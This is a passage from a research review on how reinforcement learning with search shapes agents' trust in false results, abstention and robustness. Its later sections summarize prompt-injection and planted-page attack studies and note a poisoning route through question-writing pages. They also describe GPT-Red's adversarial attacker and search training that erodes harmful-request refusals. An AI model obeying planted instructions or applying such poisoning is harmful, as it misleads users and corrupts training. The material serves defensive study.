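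On seven ordinary test sets, the starting model answered about 29 of every 100 questions correctly and 41 wrongly, and abstained on the other 30. After exact-match training, it abstained on only about 2, with roughly 8 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones. That change benefits a user only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Exact match doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the training was a clear success by that measure.

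This loss can occur without search. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using PPO and a reward for correct answers but no tools. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know.

Refusals became rarer in every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The researchers had deleted the detail that the list starts at 1, which left infinitely many possible lists. A trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

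Shi and colleagues then kept the training method but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on a set of solvable school problems was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. Whether reinforcement learning removes refusals evidently depends on whether the training ever rewards them.

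The same model refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although it was trained only on mathematics. That figure is harder to interpret because the study's five sets of answerable questions were all mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored at least as well. The 10% mixture had little effect on the smallest model, which refused 4% of the unanswerable word problems and needed a larger share of unanswerable examples.

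These experiments test whether a model knows when to answer. They don't test whether it trusts sources too much, because the mathematics problems involve no sources. They are still relevant to search agents because the reward is the same, and because an agent that never abstains has to give the answer from a doubtful page when it has no better candidate.

### Swapped reliability labels

In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested how reinforcement learning changes a model's response to explicit signs of reliability. They gave fact-checking models a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its source's name and a label such as HIGH or LOW trust. Each model had to give a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information, state its confidence, and decide whether to search further.

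In their test, TrustSwap, the researchers swapped the HIGH and LOW labels, left the evidence text unchanged and asked again. The models always output their most probable next word, so any difference between the two answers came from the labels. The main test used 984 real-world claims with evidence from the web. Su and colleagues counted verdict changes only where the model had stated a confidence of at least 70% in one of its two answers.

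Two Qwen3 models were trained with GRPO and a reward that did not use the labels. In the table, a reversal is a change between "supported" and "refuted", and an abstention change is a move to or from "not enough information".

| | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 7.6% | 8.9% | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| Reversal | 1.2% | 1.9% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Abstention change | 6.4% | 7.0% | 6.3% | 12.5% |

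After reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model changed its verdict more often in all six combinations of dataset and prompt, by 1.9 to 6.8 points. The increase appeared in all five training runs for every combination. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the change ranged from a 1.5-point fall to a 1.3-point rise. Size may not explain the difference between the models, because Su and colleagues had to train the larger one at a quarter of the smaller one's learning rate to keep it stable.

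Su and colleagues treat every verdict change as a fault. They think the content of the evidence should decide the verdict, while labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it requests further searches. They acknowledge that other rules are defensible. Some of these changes look reasonable under the definition of calibrated source skepticism, because someone who believed the labels might well respond the same way. For example, one claim was that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two pages from ice.gov. With HIGH labels, the trained 4-billion-parameter model rated the claim as supported, with 95% confidence. With LOW labels, it answered "not enough information", lowered its confidence and requested a search.

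Reversals are much harder to defend, because when every label falls from HIGH to LOW together, the reader has less reason to believe the evidence but no new reason to believe the opposite. In the larger model, reversals fell by more than a third after reinforcement learning, while abstention changes doubled. Its confidence also dropped slightly more when trusted sources lost their labels, by 12.4 points compared with 11.0 before. This model became more responsive to signs of unreliability, and so less credulous.

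The training data complicate this conclusion. Every training claim with a LOW source had "refuted" as its correct verdict, so a model could earn some of its reward by reading the labels. Reversals became rarer, whereas they should have become more common if the model had simply learned that LOW means refuted. The correlation may still have taught the model to pay attention to the labels.

A more important difference from Search-R1 was that "Not enough information" was the correct verdict for about 30% of the training examples, so training often rewarded abstaining. The larger model gave that verdict on 16% of the test claims before training and 26% afterward. Agents trained on Search-R1's answerable questions abstained less after training. Part of the increase in label-driven changes may simply be because the trained model is more likely to abstain, so a label can change more of its verdicts.

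The runs were short, with 25 steps and 311 training claims, and the models only stated whether they would search. Su and colleagues also tried a remedy called trust-swap augmentation, which trains on each claim with both sets of labels.

### Little change, or the opposite

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, by a different team from *EchoSpec*, also compares models before and after training. Yang and colleagues trained three open models of 20 to 31 billion parameters with GRPO, rewarding correct answers on a mixture of true and false search results. The rate of adopting false results fell from 83.1% to 80.6% in Qwen3-30B, but rose from 68.8% to 71.3% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 67.2% to 68.1% in Gemma-4-31B. Accuracy when the search results were correct changed by less than a percentage point in each model. Because the training included false results, the experiment tests a remedy as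 much as it tests ordinary outcome reward. Still, such small and mixed changes give little support to the idea that GRPO by itself strongly increases or decreases trust in search results.

The clearest opposite result still comes from the key-and-hammer game. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained their ordinary starting models with six combinations of training objective and group size, and all six moved decisions toward the better tool. Those models could see the usual tool fail, and they already switched tools fairly often before training. Neither was true of the Qwen models in the echo tests.

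A difference between two finished agents is not necessarily evidence about training. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with generated documents and varied how trustworthy they looked. Search-R1 answered 78–80% of questions correctly whether none, half or all of the documents came from disreputable-looking sites, and its abstention rate did not clearly change. GPT-5-mini, set to use little reasoning, abstained on 14.0% of questions when the sites looked reputable and 22.5% when they all looked disreputable.

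Rousseau and colleagues suggest that narrow rewards in reinforcement learning produce brittle agents. But they did not test the models those agents were trained from, and the agents also differ in size, prompts and earlier training. The dubious-looking documents in this part of the test were factually correct, so Search-R1 lost nothing by using them. Its indifference to how documents look fits the definition of credulity, but the experiment can't show whether search training caused it.

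Search training can weaken other behaviors that its reward doesn't measure. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* compares search-trained models with the instruction-tuned versions they came from, at sizes from 3 to 32 billion parameters. When the researchers made each model begin its response with a tool call, the search-trained models issued many more harmful queries. Refusal rates fell by up to 41.2%, and the decline appeared after as few as 50 training steps. The study tested harmful requests rather than false search results, but the decline was similar in speed to the loss of abstention in *EchoSpec*.

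### What the comparisons leave out

No one has published a comparison of a frontier model just before and just after its training with search. The largest search-trained models in the echo and label tests have 8 billion parameters, and the larger Qwen models in the echo audit had no search training. Before training, a much larger model might doubt search results more, which training could strengthen, or abstain from answering more often, which training could reduce.

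The echo tests used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and the label tests supplied the evidence in advance. Yang and colleagues note that live search adds changing rankings, compromised sites and pages written to rank highly in search results. The refusal study includes web search, but it is about harmful requests. The *EchoSpec* audit covers seven released agents but not DeepResearcher, which was trained on the open web.

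Nobody has measured an agent's override rate with a tool other than search, such as a code executor, before and after training with that tool.

A better test of search training would also score the same questions before and after training. Researchers could use only questions that the model answers correctly both times, keep the prompt fixed, and record whether each false result leads to a false answer, an abstention or another search. With several training runs for each model, this would show whether an agent has come to trust its sources or has only stopped declining to answer.

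## What changes when the training search is the open web

An agent that trains on a fixed copy of Wikipedia sees few false passages. The open web contains many more false pages. Whether an agent learns to doubt them depends on who controls the search results, where the answer key comes from and whether the agent can find better evidence.

### Frozen, simulated and live search

With a frozen corpus, the developers choose the documents once and can inspect or alter any of them. The documents stay the same from one experiment to the next, but they can still include the web's errors. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trains an agent on ClueWeb22, a stored snapshot of the web, and uses live search only for testing. *REDSearcher* (2026) combines Wikipedia with saved web pages, tens of millions of documents in all, and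 deliberately includes distracting material.

*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search engine with a language model that makes up the results. For each query, this simulator writes five documents of about 30 words. Its prompt contains the training question, the correct answer and an instruction to make the documents either "useful" or "noisy". To teach it the difference, the researchers had a language model judge whether real search results contained enough information to answer the query. "Noisy" therefore means only that a document lacks enough information. It may be vague, irrelevant or wrong, and the labels don't distinguish between these cases.

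Noisy documents become more common as training goes on. With the default setting, by step $i$ of $m$ their probability has covered this fraction of the distance from its starting value to its final value:

$$\frac{4^{i/m}-1}{3}$$

Halfway through training, the fraction is only a third, so most of the difficulty comes late. In tests with Google, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 40.9% exact matches, compared with 39.5% for the same model trained on real search results. Simulated results were evidently good enough for teaching the model to search, but they are less promising for teaching it to doubt what it finds, because a simulator with the correct answer in its prompt will tend to write documents that agree with that answer.

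In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the live web. The agent can make up to ten tool calls per question to search or open pages, and a second agent extracts the relevant text from each page. The reward depends on how many words the answer shares with the answer key. Site owners write the pages, a search company ranks them, and nobody tells the developers which ones are false.

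| Training search | Who controls the content | Does anyone know which pages are false? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen corpus | The developers | Not usually, but they can check or alter pages |
| Simulated search | The developers, through the simulator's prompt | Not in ZeroSearch, although a prompt could specify it |
| Live web | Site owners and the search company | No |

Live results can also change between two rollouts on the same question, so one may score higher because it received a better page rather than because it judged the page better. DeepResearcher reduces this problem by reusing the results of identical queries for a set period, such as seven days. The agent in *ModalSearcher* (2026), which searches for both text and images, stores results within each group of rollouts. Lin and colleagues describe a mixed approach in WebSailor-V2, which uses a simulator for quick experiments and the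 real web for final training.

### Do agents learn to cross-check without being told to?

Zheng and colleagues report that DeepResearcher learned to cross-check sources even though its reward depended only on its answer. In one example, the agent found the right answer with its first tool call and then kept searching to verify it. In another, it declined to answer after failing to find what it needed. The researchers chose these as two of four illustrative cases, and they don't report how often the agent cross-checked, or how often the same model did so before training. The average number of tool calls rose during training, but an agent may make extra calls to find missing information rather than to test what it has found.

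In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, allowing it up to 128 turns per question. On one hard question they describe, the trained agent found the answer, "Mice", and then spent more turns verifying its earlier conclusions. An agent that used QwQ without this training didn't verify its conclusions on the same question. But the two agents also had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

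Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent trained with real-time search and presents two selected examples of its "emergent abilities". According to ThakiCloud's *Complete Analysis of Moonshot AI Kimi-Researcher*, one was resolving conflicts between sources, for example by comparing translations and versions of a classical text.

Kimi-Researcher's reward also discourages extra checks. In a correct rollout of $T$ steps, step $i$ receives $r\gamma^{T-i}$, where $r$ is the outcome reward and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, the first step of a 10-step rollout receives $0.63r$. If the agent adds two steps to confirm its answer, the first step receives $0.57r$. This discount makes $c$ positive in the checking inequality.

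Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, measured how often agents check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on web research questions with an outcome reward and used a second language model to look for particular behaviors in Qwen's rollouts before and after training.

| Behavior | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
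| Verifying information across sources | 28.3% | 25.2% |
| Assessing the authority of sources | 18.1% | 9.8% |
| Recognizing and correcting its own mistakes | 39.7% | 11.2% |

The model's overall scores on web tasks rose, so it became better at finding answers while checking less. This is one small model, and the counts depend on what it wrote in its reasoning. The researchers didn't compare live with frozen search, so the decline in checking can't be attributed to the open web. Still, these rates are stronger evidence than a few chosen examples, which suggest the opposite.

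Some developers have since built checking into their agents. *SearchArt* (2026) describes a tool that scores how well the evidence supports a candidate answer, and the agent can finish only when the score exceeds 90 out of 100. Because the score measures support, a wrong answer might pass if a false page clearly states it. *FALCA* (2026) adds a falsifier to every rollout. Since the checking in these agents is built in, it is not evidence that live search taught them to check.

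### Real errors as practice in doubt

Live search could affect the trust an agent learns to place in its tools in four ways. It gives the agent real errors to practice on, lets errors spread from web pages into answer keys, returns many copies of the same claim, and lets outsiders write some of the training text. Researchers have measured how common some of these conditions are, but not how they change an agent's trust over a training run with live search.

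The argument for training on live search depends on the web containing real errors. Gao and colleagues give the example of China's medals at the 2012 London Olympics. Because of doping disqualifications, some pages list 38 gold, 27 silver and 22 bronze, while others list 39, 31 and 22. An agent may lose the reward if it repeats the first count it finds, but it can earn the reward by tracing the conflict to official reports. The web therefore contains both errors and a way to correct them, which the checking inequality requires.

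It is uncertain how often such practice would occur. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 queries that different kinds of people might enter into Google. The searches returned 8,933 results. GPT-4.1 flagged 380 of them (4.3%, or nearly four for every ten queries) as probable content farms, which are sites that publish large numbers of shallow articles to attract search traffic. The 4.3% doesn't measure how often results are wrong, since content farms can publish accurate text and reputable sites can make errors. The labels are also one model's judgments.

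Dong and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without Google. Search changed the answer to 46 of them. The researchers read these cases and found that in most, the model was more willing to accept risky treatments when it used search, often after reading sources such as personal blogs. The experiment had no answer key, so it doesn't show how many of the new answers were wrong.

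An agent trained on live search may get less practice in doubting what it finds than the open web could provide. Zheng and colleagues removed questions likely to produce unreliable search results, including time-sensitive ones such as who currently runs Apple. They also removed every question that the starting model answered correctly in any of ten attempts without searching, so that it would learn to search instead of relying on memory. As a result, DeepResearcher could learn to compare pages but rarely had the chance to earn a reward by trusting its own knowledge over a false page, which is the situation the override rate measures.

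The idea that real errors teach agents to doubt search results is therefore only an argument so far. To test it, researchers would need to know how many false pages an agent encountered during training and how its response to them changed.

### When the answer key repeats the page's error

Developers need many hard questions, and they often have a language model write them from documents. An error in a document can then become the "correct" answer. *TRACE* (2026) describes a check in which a second language model answers the question from the source documents without seeing the proposed answer. The developers discard the question if the two answers differ. This catches mistakes in question writing, but if the document is wrong, both models will probably reach the same wrong answer. Gao and colleagues similarly check their synthetic questions against the facts used to write them, some of which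 come from Wikipedia.

Suppose a web page gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, but the bridge opened in 1934. One model writes a question from the page, and a second model reads the same page and confirms the answer, so the answer key lists 1932. During training, the agent attempts the question eight times.

| Rollouts | What the agent does | Score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Believes the page and answers 1932 | 1 | +0.77 |
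| 2 | Checks the official records and answers 1934 | 0 | −1.29 |
| 1 | Finds the conflict and abstains | 0 | −1.29 |

The mean score is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Because the answer key is wrong, a reward that works as designed makes the agent more likely to believe the page and less likely to check the records or abstain.

Whether this outweighs the practice in doubt depends on how often keys and pages share errors. Let $e$ be the share of questions for which the agent finds a false page, and $s$ the share of those for which the key repeats the error. On these questions, an agent that believes the page scores 1 with probability $s$, and an agent that always finds the truth scores 1 with probability $1-s$. Perfect fact-checking therefore changes the average score by

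$$e(1-2s)$$

If 5% of questions lead to a false page and the answer key repeats one in five of those errors, an agent that checks facts perfectly scores 30 more points per 1,000 questions than one that trusts every page. If the key repeats four in five, the checking agent scores 30 fewer. More false pages make the difference larger, but its direction depends on whether $s$, the share of errors the key repeats, is above or below one half. No figure for $s$ is available for questions written from live pages.

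Rewards can also be faulty offline. *SearchGym* (2026) reports that misaligned data corrupts the reward signal in existing offline training. Answer keys can also go out of date. If a frozen corpus dates from the same period as the key, an old page may match the old key, and the agent is rewarded for believing outdated text. On the live web, the current page may contradict the key, so the agent loses the reward for believing accurate text. Removing time-sensitive questions, as Zheng and colleagues did, avoids both problems but removes practice in judging whether a page is out of date.

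Live search doesn't always create this effect. DeepResearcher's questions came from existing collections, and Zheng and colleagues note that the answers come from Wikipedia. When another site disagrees with Wikipedia, siding with Wikipedia will usually earn the reward. That could teach the agent a useful preference for Wikipedia, but the agent would favor Wikipedia's answer even when it is wrong.

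### Many pages, one source

When many sites copy a claim, an agent may mistake them for independent sources. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, studied 256 logged training rollouts of Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All 256 had passed the check on their final answers, but in 33.2% of them the answer cited several web addresses whose evidence came from the same original source.

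An outcome reward can't correct a rollout that cites more support than it has. Zhao and colleagues describe four rollouts that all answer "1945" and receive a reward of 1. One cites two independent sources, and another cites three pages that all draw on one source. A third ignores conflicting evidence it found, and the fourth cites the conflicting evidence as support.

The 33.2% figure measures how often agents cited copies, not whether training made them give repeated claims more weight. The echo experiments, in which copies crowded the original evidence out of the search results, used a frozen corpus. Copying is harder to trace on the live web, because a site may rewrite an article without naming its source. An agent that picks whichever claim appears on the most pages would still earn the reward whenever that claim is true, which is probably most of the time.

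### Text that outsiders plant

Anyone can publish a web page, and a search engine may return it to an agent. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT that exposed his private key. ChatGPT's search had returned a scam page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and ChatGPT had taken the code from that page. The account comes from a social media thread and concerns a product in use, not an agent in training, but it shows that a planted page can reach a user through AI search.

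To test this systematically, Dong and colleagues added one unreliable page to genuine Google results. They wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, hidden instructions and misinformation. The page always came last in the first set of results, and some agents could search again for better sources. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent's response contained the intended harm.

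| Model | All risks, one fixed search | All risks, agent chooses its searches | Misinformation only, agent chooses its searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8% | 4.6% | 10.6% |
| Average of 17 models | 63.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

The misinformation column is the most relevant to credulity, because obeying a hidden instruction is a different fault. The results vary very widely, and even the best models here date from 2025. Agents did better when they chose their own searches, which suggests that further evidence helped some of them reject the page.

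The test's design probably raises the averages. The researchers kept only cases in which the planted page misled Qwen3-8B and the genuine results alone did not. The scenarios also concern events after the models' training data end, so the models could seldom refute a page from their own knowledge. One question asked for evidence that a new migraine drug called "Neurozap" causes severe liver damage. All the rates are for cases in which an unreliable page has already reached the agent, so they don't measure how often an ordinary search ends in harm.

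A warning in the prompt helped little. Using GPT-4.1-mini to filter out suspicious pages before the agent saw them cut successful attacks by roughly half, although the filter caught only 44.2% of the planted pages. The same model was among the easiest to mislead when it answered questions itself. As in the earlier tests with news sites, a model that could judge sources didn't always use that judgment when answering.

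If planted pages appeared during training, their effect would depend on the answer key. A correct key could teach the agent to doubt such pages, but if the developers wrote the question and its answer from a planted page, training would reward the agent for believing it. Someone who wanted to make agents more trusting would therefore do better to plant false content in the pages developers use to write questions than only in the search results. This is still only an argument, because SafeSearch tested finished models and did not train any on planted pages.

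## Putting false and failing results into training

On the open web, developers may not know which results are false, and the same errors may appear in the answer key. Planting false results in training avoids both problems. But developers still have to choose which faults to plant, and much of the research on robust agents concerns faults that an agent can see.

### Faults an agent can see and faults it can't

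A visible fault is a tool result that shows something has gone wrong, such as a timeout, an error message or text that breaks off mid-sentence. After a timeout, the agent can call the tool again without judging what is true. A false result looks like any other result, and repeating the call may return the same falsehood, as happened with the altered code executor in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

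An agent could cope with visible faults by repeating each call until it gets a normal-looking result and then believing that result. Suppose that 10% of calls fail visibly, 10% return a false result and 80% return a true one, independently each time. An agent that never retries answers correctly in 80% of cases, answers falsely in 10%, and gets no result in the other 10%. An agent that retries after every visible failure ends up with a true result in 88.9% of cases (80/90) and a false one in 11.1%. An outcome reward would reinforce retrying because it produces more right answers, but the agent would also give slightly more false answers and would trust normal-looking results just as much as before.

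Cut-off text can be either kind of fault. If the break is visible, the agent can request the rest. If the software drops the last three rows of a table without any notice, the remaining rows are true but may still lead the agent to a false answer.

### Practice with failing tools

Too many visible faults can make training worse. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips by looking up flights, hotels and restaurants in a local database. During training, each tool call had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. When tested with tools that never failed, the model had about the same success rate if the chance of failure in training had been 5% or less. At 10%, its success rate dropped clearly, and training was slower and less stable.

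A 10% failure rate per call affects far more than 10% of rollouts. The example plans the researchers used to prepare their models averaged about nine tool calls. At that length, 37% of rollouts would contain at least one failure at the 5% rate, and 61% at the 10% rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the failures prevented many rollouts from succeeding, leaving the model too few rewards to learn from. The test had no failures, so it measures how much they impaired training, not whether the model got better at handling them.

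An agent can also become more persistent without encountering a failing tool in training. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 199 short tasks and on versions of those tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance. In one group of disturbances, the model's first tool call returned an error, and the model got full credit if it then made the right call.

The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a method they call ToolRL-DR. It borrows an idea from robotics, which is to vary training conditions widely so that real conditions are less likely to be unfamiliar. Its training examples included requests with typing errors, duplicate tools in the tool list, and tools with misleading names or descriptions, but no runtime errors. An otherwise identical model trained on clean examples lost 31.5 percentage points of accuracy when its first call failed. The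 ToolRL-DR model lost 23.1 points, about 27% less.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more persistent retrying, and their counts of failed attempts support this. The cleanly trained model failed 808 times after an error. It gave up without another call in 380 of those cases and made a wrong call in nearly all the others. The ToolRL-DR model failed 702 times. It gave up much less often, in about 240 cases, but made slightly more wrong calls, about 462. An agent that learns to keep trying after an error has not necessarily learned to question a result when there is no error.

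In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a method called NoisyAgent to train agents for tasks such as customer service and food delivery, exposing them to both visible faults and misleading content. During training, a separate language model altered some of the tool results. It made some calls fail, cut some results short, added irrelevant details to others and put incorrect or inconsistent information into the rest. It also made some simulated users vague, changeable or long-winded, while keeping every task solvable.

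The agent made 64 attempts at each task. None had noise at the start of training, and at most half did later. The software compared the success rates of clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks. Whenever the gap for one type of noise fell below 0.05, the software made that noise harder and more common.

The method also calculates GRPO-style advantages separately for clean and noisy rollouts. For example, the agent might succeed in three of four clean rollouts and one of four noisy ones on the same task.

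| Rollout | Advantage, all eight compared together | Advantage, clean and noisy compared separately |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, succeeded | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean, failed | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy, succeeded | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Noisy, failed | −1.00 | −0.58 |

When the calculation treats all eight rollouts as one group, a success under noise gets no more advantage than an easier success without it. Grouping the noisy and clean rollouts separately gives the rare success under noise three times the advantage of a clean one, and training penalizes a failure under noise less. Chance still affects the advantages within the noisy group, because the software alters results at random and one rollout may get a worse fault than another.

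Chen and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with the same training algorithm without noise. On noisy tests, an 8-billion-parameter model had an average success rate across six kinds of task of 25.9% with NoisyAgent and 22.1% without it. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the rates were 32.1% and 27.5%. Both models also did one to two points better on clean tests with NoisyAgent. Several of the same researchers built the noisy test, which, like NoisyAgent, divides noise into user and tool noise, so the test may have included kinds of fault the agents had already seen in training.

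The results for food delivery, with the 8-billion-parameter model, show how much the mixture matters.

| Training | Success with noise | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Mixed rollouts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Mixed rollouts, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Training with noise in every rollout gave worse results than training with no noise, even on the noisy test. A likely reason is that the agent seldom succeeded, so few groups of rollouts contained a success to learn from. Keeping some rollouts clean mattered much more than raising the difficulty gradually.

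These scores don't show whether the agents learned to doubt false content. Chen and colleagues report overall success but not how often agents repeated a misleading result, and they don't test the four kinds of tool noise separately, so the whole gain could have come from handling failed calls and vague users. On noisy retail tasks, the NoisyAgent model averaged 11.4 tool calls, compared with 13.7 for the model trained without noise. The NoisyAgent model may have stopped making pointless retries, but it evidently didn't improve by making more calls to check its results.

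### Practice with false search results

Yang and colleagues used several methods to train their three open models on plausible falsehoods. One method, GRPO, changed the models' adoption of false search results only slightly. The training questions covered lesser-known subjects and facts that change over time, with search results written for the purpose.

Two of the methods were forms of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. The first used 194 successful examples with correct search results. The second, which the researchers call recovery training, added 64 examples in which a model had resisted a false result. Another method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), used 327 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair reacted to the same false result, and DPO trained the model to prefer the one that resisted it.

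For GRPO, the researchers paired each of 452 questions with one correct and one falsified set of search results, so half the training prompts contained false results. Each cell in the table gives the adoption rate for plausible false results, followed by accuracy when the results were correct.

| Model | Before training | Recovery SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1% / 92.8% | 78.6% / 90.7% | 78.4% / 91.1% | 80.6% / 92.1% |
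| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8% / 94.5% | 78.6% / 85.6% | 67.4% / 93.8% | 71.3% / 94.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% / 95.5% | 71.6% / 91.9% | 66.1% / 95.2% | 68.1% / 95.5% |

None of the changes under GRPO was clearly larger than chance. The 95% interval for the change ran from −6.0 to +1.0 points for Qwen, −1.6 to +6.6 for GPT-OSS and −0.9 to +2.6 for Gemma. This amount of training may have produced a small improvement, but the experiment rules out a large one. Only Qwen showed a decrease, and Yang and colleagues had used different settings for handling long text when they tested it before and after training.

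DPO lowered adoption in all three models, but only the decline in Qwen was clearly larger than chance. SFT on correct results alone changed adoption by −1.2 points in Qwen, +12.1 in GPT-OSS and −6.1 in Gemma, while accuracy with correct results fell by 1.2, 11.0 and 7.2 points. All the SFT examples came from Qwen models, so GPT-OSS and Gemma were trained to imitate another model's answers, which may explain why they lost more accuracy.

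The GRPO data probably limited what the models could learn. The researchers used four types of falsified prompts, with 113 of each. In the first three, the false answer was plausible, unrelated to the question or made up. Only the fourth type is described as also containing the true answer, which appeared in four of the five search results. Abstaining scored zero, so on the other three types the model could earn a reward only if it already knew the answer.

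Suppose a model had a 5% chance of giving the true answer despite a plausible false result. GRPO sampled four attempts per prompt, so a group would contain at least one success with probability $1-0.95^4$, or 18.5%. The model would then have learned from only about 21 of the 113 groups with a plausible falsehood and no true result, which is very few by the standard of the key-and-hammer game.

The prompts that did contain the truth may have taught the agent to choose the most frequent answer, since that can earn the reward when four results out of five are true. The test removed the true answer from the search results, so this habit would lead to the false one. A model that had learned to compare sources carefully would also have found no true answer in the results. A model could therefore do well on the test by using its own knowledge or by abstaining, but not by weighing evidence well.

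Yang and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher model's word probabilities. They used Gemma-4-12B as the student and varied the share of training prompts that included false results.

| Prompts with false results | Adoption | Accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.1% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 80.6% | 71.8% |
| 25% | 82.2% | 73.0% |
| 80% | 81.3% | 58.6% |

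Raising the share of false results in training from 10% to 80% did not visibly reduce how often the models adopted the false answer, and every version of the training badly damaged accuracy. The adoption rates are hard to compare because the trained models received the false answer on only 91 to 180 of the 418 questions, compared with 359 before training. In addition, a distilled model can learn only as much doubt as its teacher's answers express.

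### Swapped labels

When Su and colleagues swapped the labels that marked sources as HIGH or LOW trust, fact-checking models changed some of their verdicts. Their remedy, trust-swap augmentation, includes each labeled training claim twice, once with its original labels and once with HIGH and LOW exchanged. The evidence and the correct verdict stay the same. GRPO compares eight rollouts for each version, keeping the two groups separate.

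Adding the swapped copies removes the accidental link between LOW labels and the verdict "refuted" in the original training data, so a claim's labels no longer help to predict its verdict.

The remedy helped the 4-billion-parameter model. On the main test, the share of confident verdicts that changed with the labels fell from 8.9% to 7.8% (95% interval for the decrease: 0.3 to 2.0 points). It fell clearly in four of six combinations of dataset and prompt, by 7% to 35% of its previous value. Accuracy didn't fall, and the model still lowered its confidence and requested more searches when sources lost their HIGH labels.

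The new training reduced only verdict changes to and from "not enough information". Reversals between "supported" and "refuted" were as common as before. In ordinary training, 29 of the tested claims had changed verdict in at least four of five runs, and all 29 still changed in at least some runs of the new training.

At 8 billion parameters, the share of changed verdicts was 14.7% with the remedy and 15.0% without it, and the interval for the difference was −2.2 to +1.3 points. Reversals rose slightly. The larger model had a lower learning rate, so it may not have had enough training for the swapped copies to matter, but Su and colleagues did not test this.

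Even where it works, trust-swap augmentation teaches a model to ignore labels rather than to calibrate its skepticism to each source. The paired examples change the label but keep the correct answer the same, so training rewards ignoring the label. That is sensible if the labels are arbitrary or an attacker can change them, but if they are accurate, a model should use them to decide between conflicting sources. Training would reward attention to reliability only if the sources labeled less reliable were wrong more often.

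### A proposed web of changing and false pages

*MetaResearcher* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training environment closer to what this requires. It would start from an existing local collection of about 32 million web pages and change it over time. Each training episode would have a simulated date, and the agent would see the pages as they stood on that date. For example, an early version of a scientific paper might report a finding, a correction might withdraw it, and a later study might confirm the finding with caveats. The environment would also include false articles that imitate respected publications, groups of credible sources that disagree, and mostly accurate articles with a few false paragraphs.

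The proposal has not yet produced any evidence. Yu and colleagues say their experiments are only planned, the 20% gain in robustness is a hypothesis, and their graph of training progress is a projection.

Their warning about quality is still useful. An agent learns nothing from false articles that are too easy to spot, and unfairly deceptive ones may teach it to distrust legitimate pages as well. Yu and colleagues plan to have people review the articles in several stages, but review alone may not reveal whether a particular agent finds an article too easy or too hard.

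### Adversaries that learn

A fixed set of false articles can also become too easy as the agent improves. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI avoided this problem in its work on prompt injection by training an attacker, also called GPT-Red, alongside the models it attacks. The attacker earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, such as getting another model to obey a hidden instruction. The defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new weaknesses, which gives the defenders harder practice.

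The second part of the defender's reward matters because a model could resist every hidden instruction by ignoring its tools, but it would then fail most tasks that depend on them. The researchers also restrict the attacker to changes a realistic adversary could make, usually to a single tool result, and give it no reward for an invalid attack.

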